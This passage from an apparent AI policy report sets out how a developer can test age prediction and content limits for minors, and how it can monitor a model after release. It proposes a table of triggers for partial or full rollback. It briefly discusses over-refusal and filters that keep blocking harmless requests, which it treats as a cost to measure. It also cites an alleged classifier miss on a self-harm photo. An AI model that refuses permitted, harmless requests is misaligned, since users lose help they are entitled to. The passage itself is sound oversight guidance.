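The developer can test age prediction and content limits separately, without exposing any child to sexual content. It can check age prediction on accounts whose owners have proved their age. For the content limits, adult testers can use accounts set up as a declared minor, a minor posing as an adult, and an adult. They should send the same conversations to the old and new models, including long ones that gradually turn sexual. They should repeat the test in products that other companies build on the model, where ChatGPT's protections may be missing.

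Outsiders should run such tests too, because a company's assurance that its protections for teenagers work is not enough. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas. That was a later product, so the result does not show that the GPT-5.2 safeguards failed.

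### A procedure for after release

A developer that accepts a safety regression should prepare before launch to reverse it. It needs the old model's violation rates in real use, to compare with the new model's, and a copy of the old model ready to redeploy. Someone outside the launch team should have the authority to order a reversal at any hour.

Random sampling alone will find too few failures in the rarest and most serious conversations. If 0.15% of conversations concern suicide and the model mishandles 2% of those, a random sample of 100,000 conversations will contain about 3 failures. If an automated classifier first picks out 10,000 conversations about suicide, reviewers can expect to find about 200 failures, enough to notice a 50% increase.

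The classifier will miss some cases. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation tool gave the last photograph Adam sent a self-harm risk of 0%. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of conversations that the classifier passed, with identifying details removed.

The thresholds below are examples, and each developer should set its own before launch.

| What to watch | What triggers action | First response | Who is told |
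|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in the category that got worse | The whole 95% confidence interval is above the limit set at release | Add a filter or tighten the rule for that subject | Head of safety the same day; business customers within a week |
| Long conversations about suicide, delusions or dependence on the chatbot | The failure rate is 1.5 times the old model's in two weekly samples | Partial reversal: send these conversations to the old model or a safer one | Head of safety and the board the same day |
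| Reports of death or serious injury | One credible report | Preserve the records and replay the conversation on both models | Head of safety and the board the same day; authorities where the law requires it |
| Test accounts posing as minors | More forbidden answers get through than with the old model | Apply the limits for minors to every account of uncertain age | Child safety team the same day; parents with linked accounts within a week |
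| Refusals of harmless requests | Users get less than half the promised improvement | Reconsider the release, because the loss is buying too little | Whoever accepted the regression |

For the most serious harms, the developer should act before the evidence is conclusive. Sending some conversations to another model for a week causes little disruption if the alarm was false.

Full withdrawal is appropriate if the developer can reproduce a severe failure and neither a filter nor a partial reversal stops it. The developer should then restore the old model for everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and tell users why. It should also directly contact businesses that built products on the model, because they may have to change their own safeguards.

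After any of these steps, the developer should add a dated entry to the model card that describes the trigger and the response. It should also test the repair on new prompts and measure over-refusal again. A temporary filter needs a review date, or it may keep blocking harmless requests after the fault is fixed.
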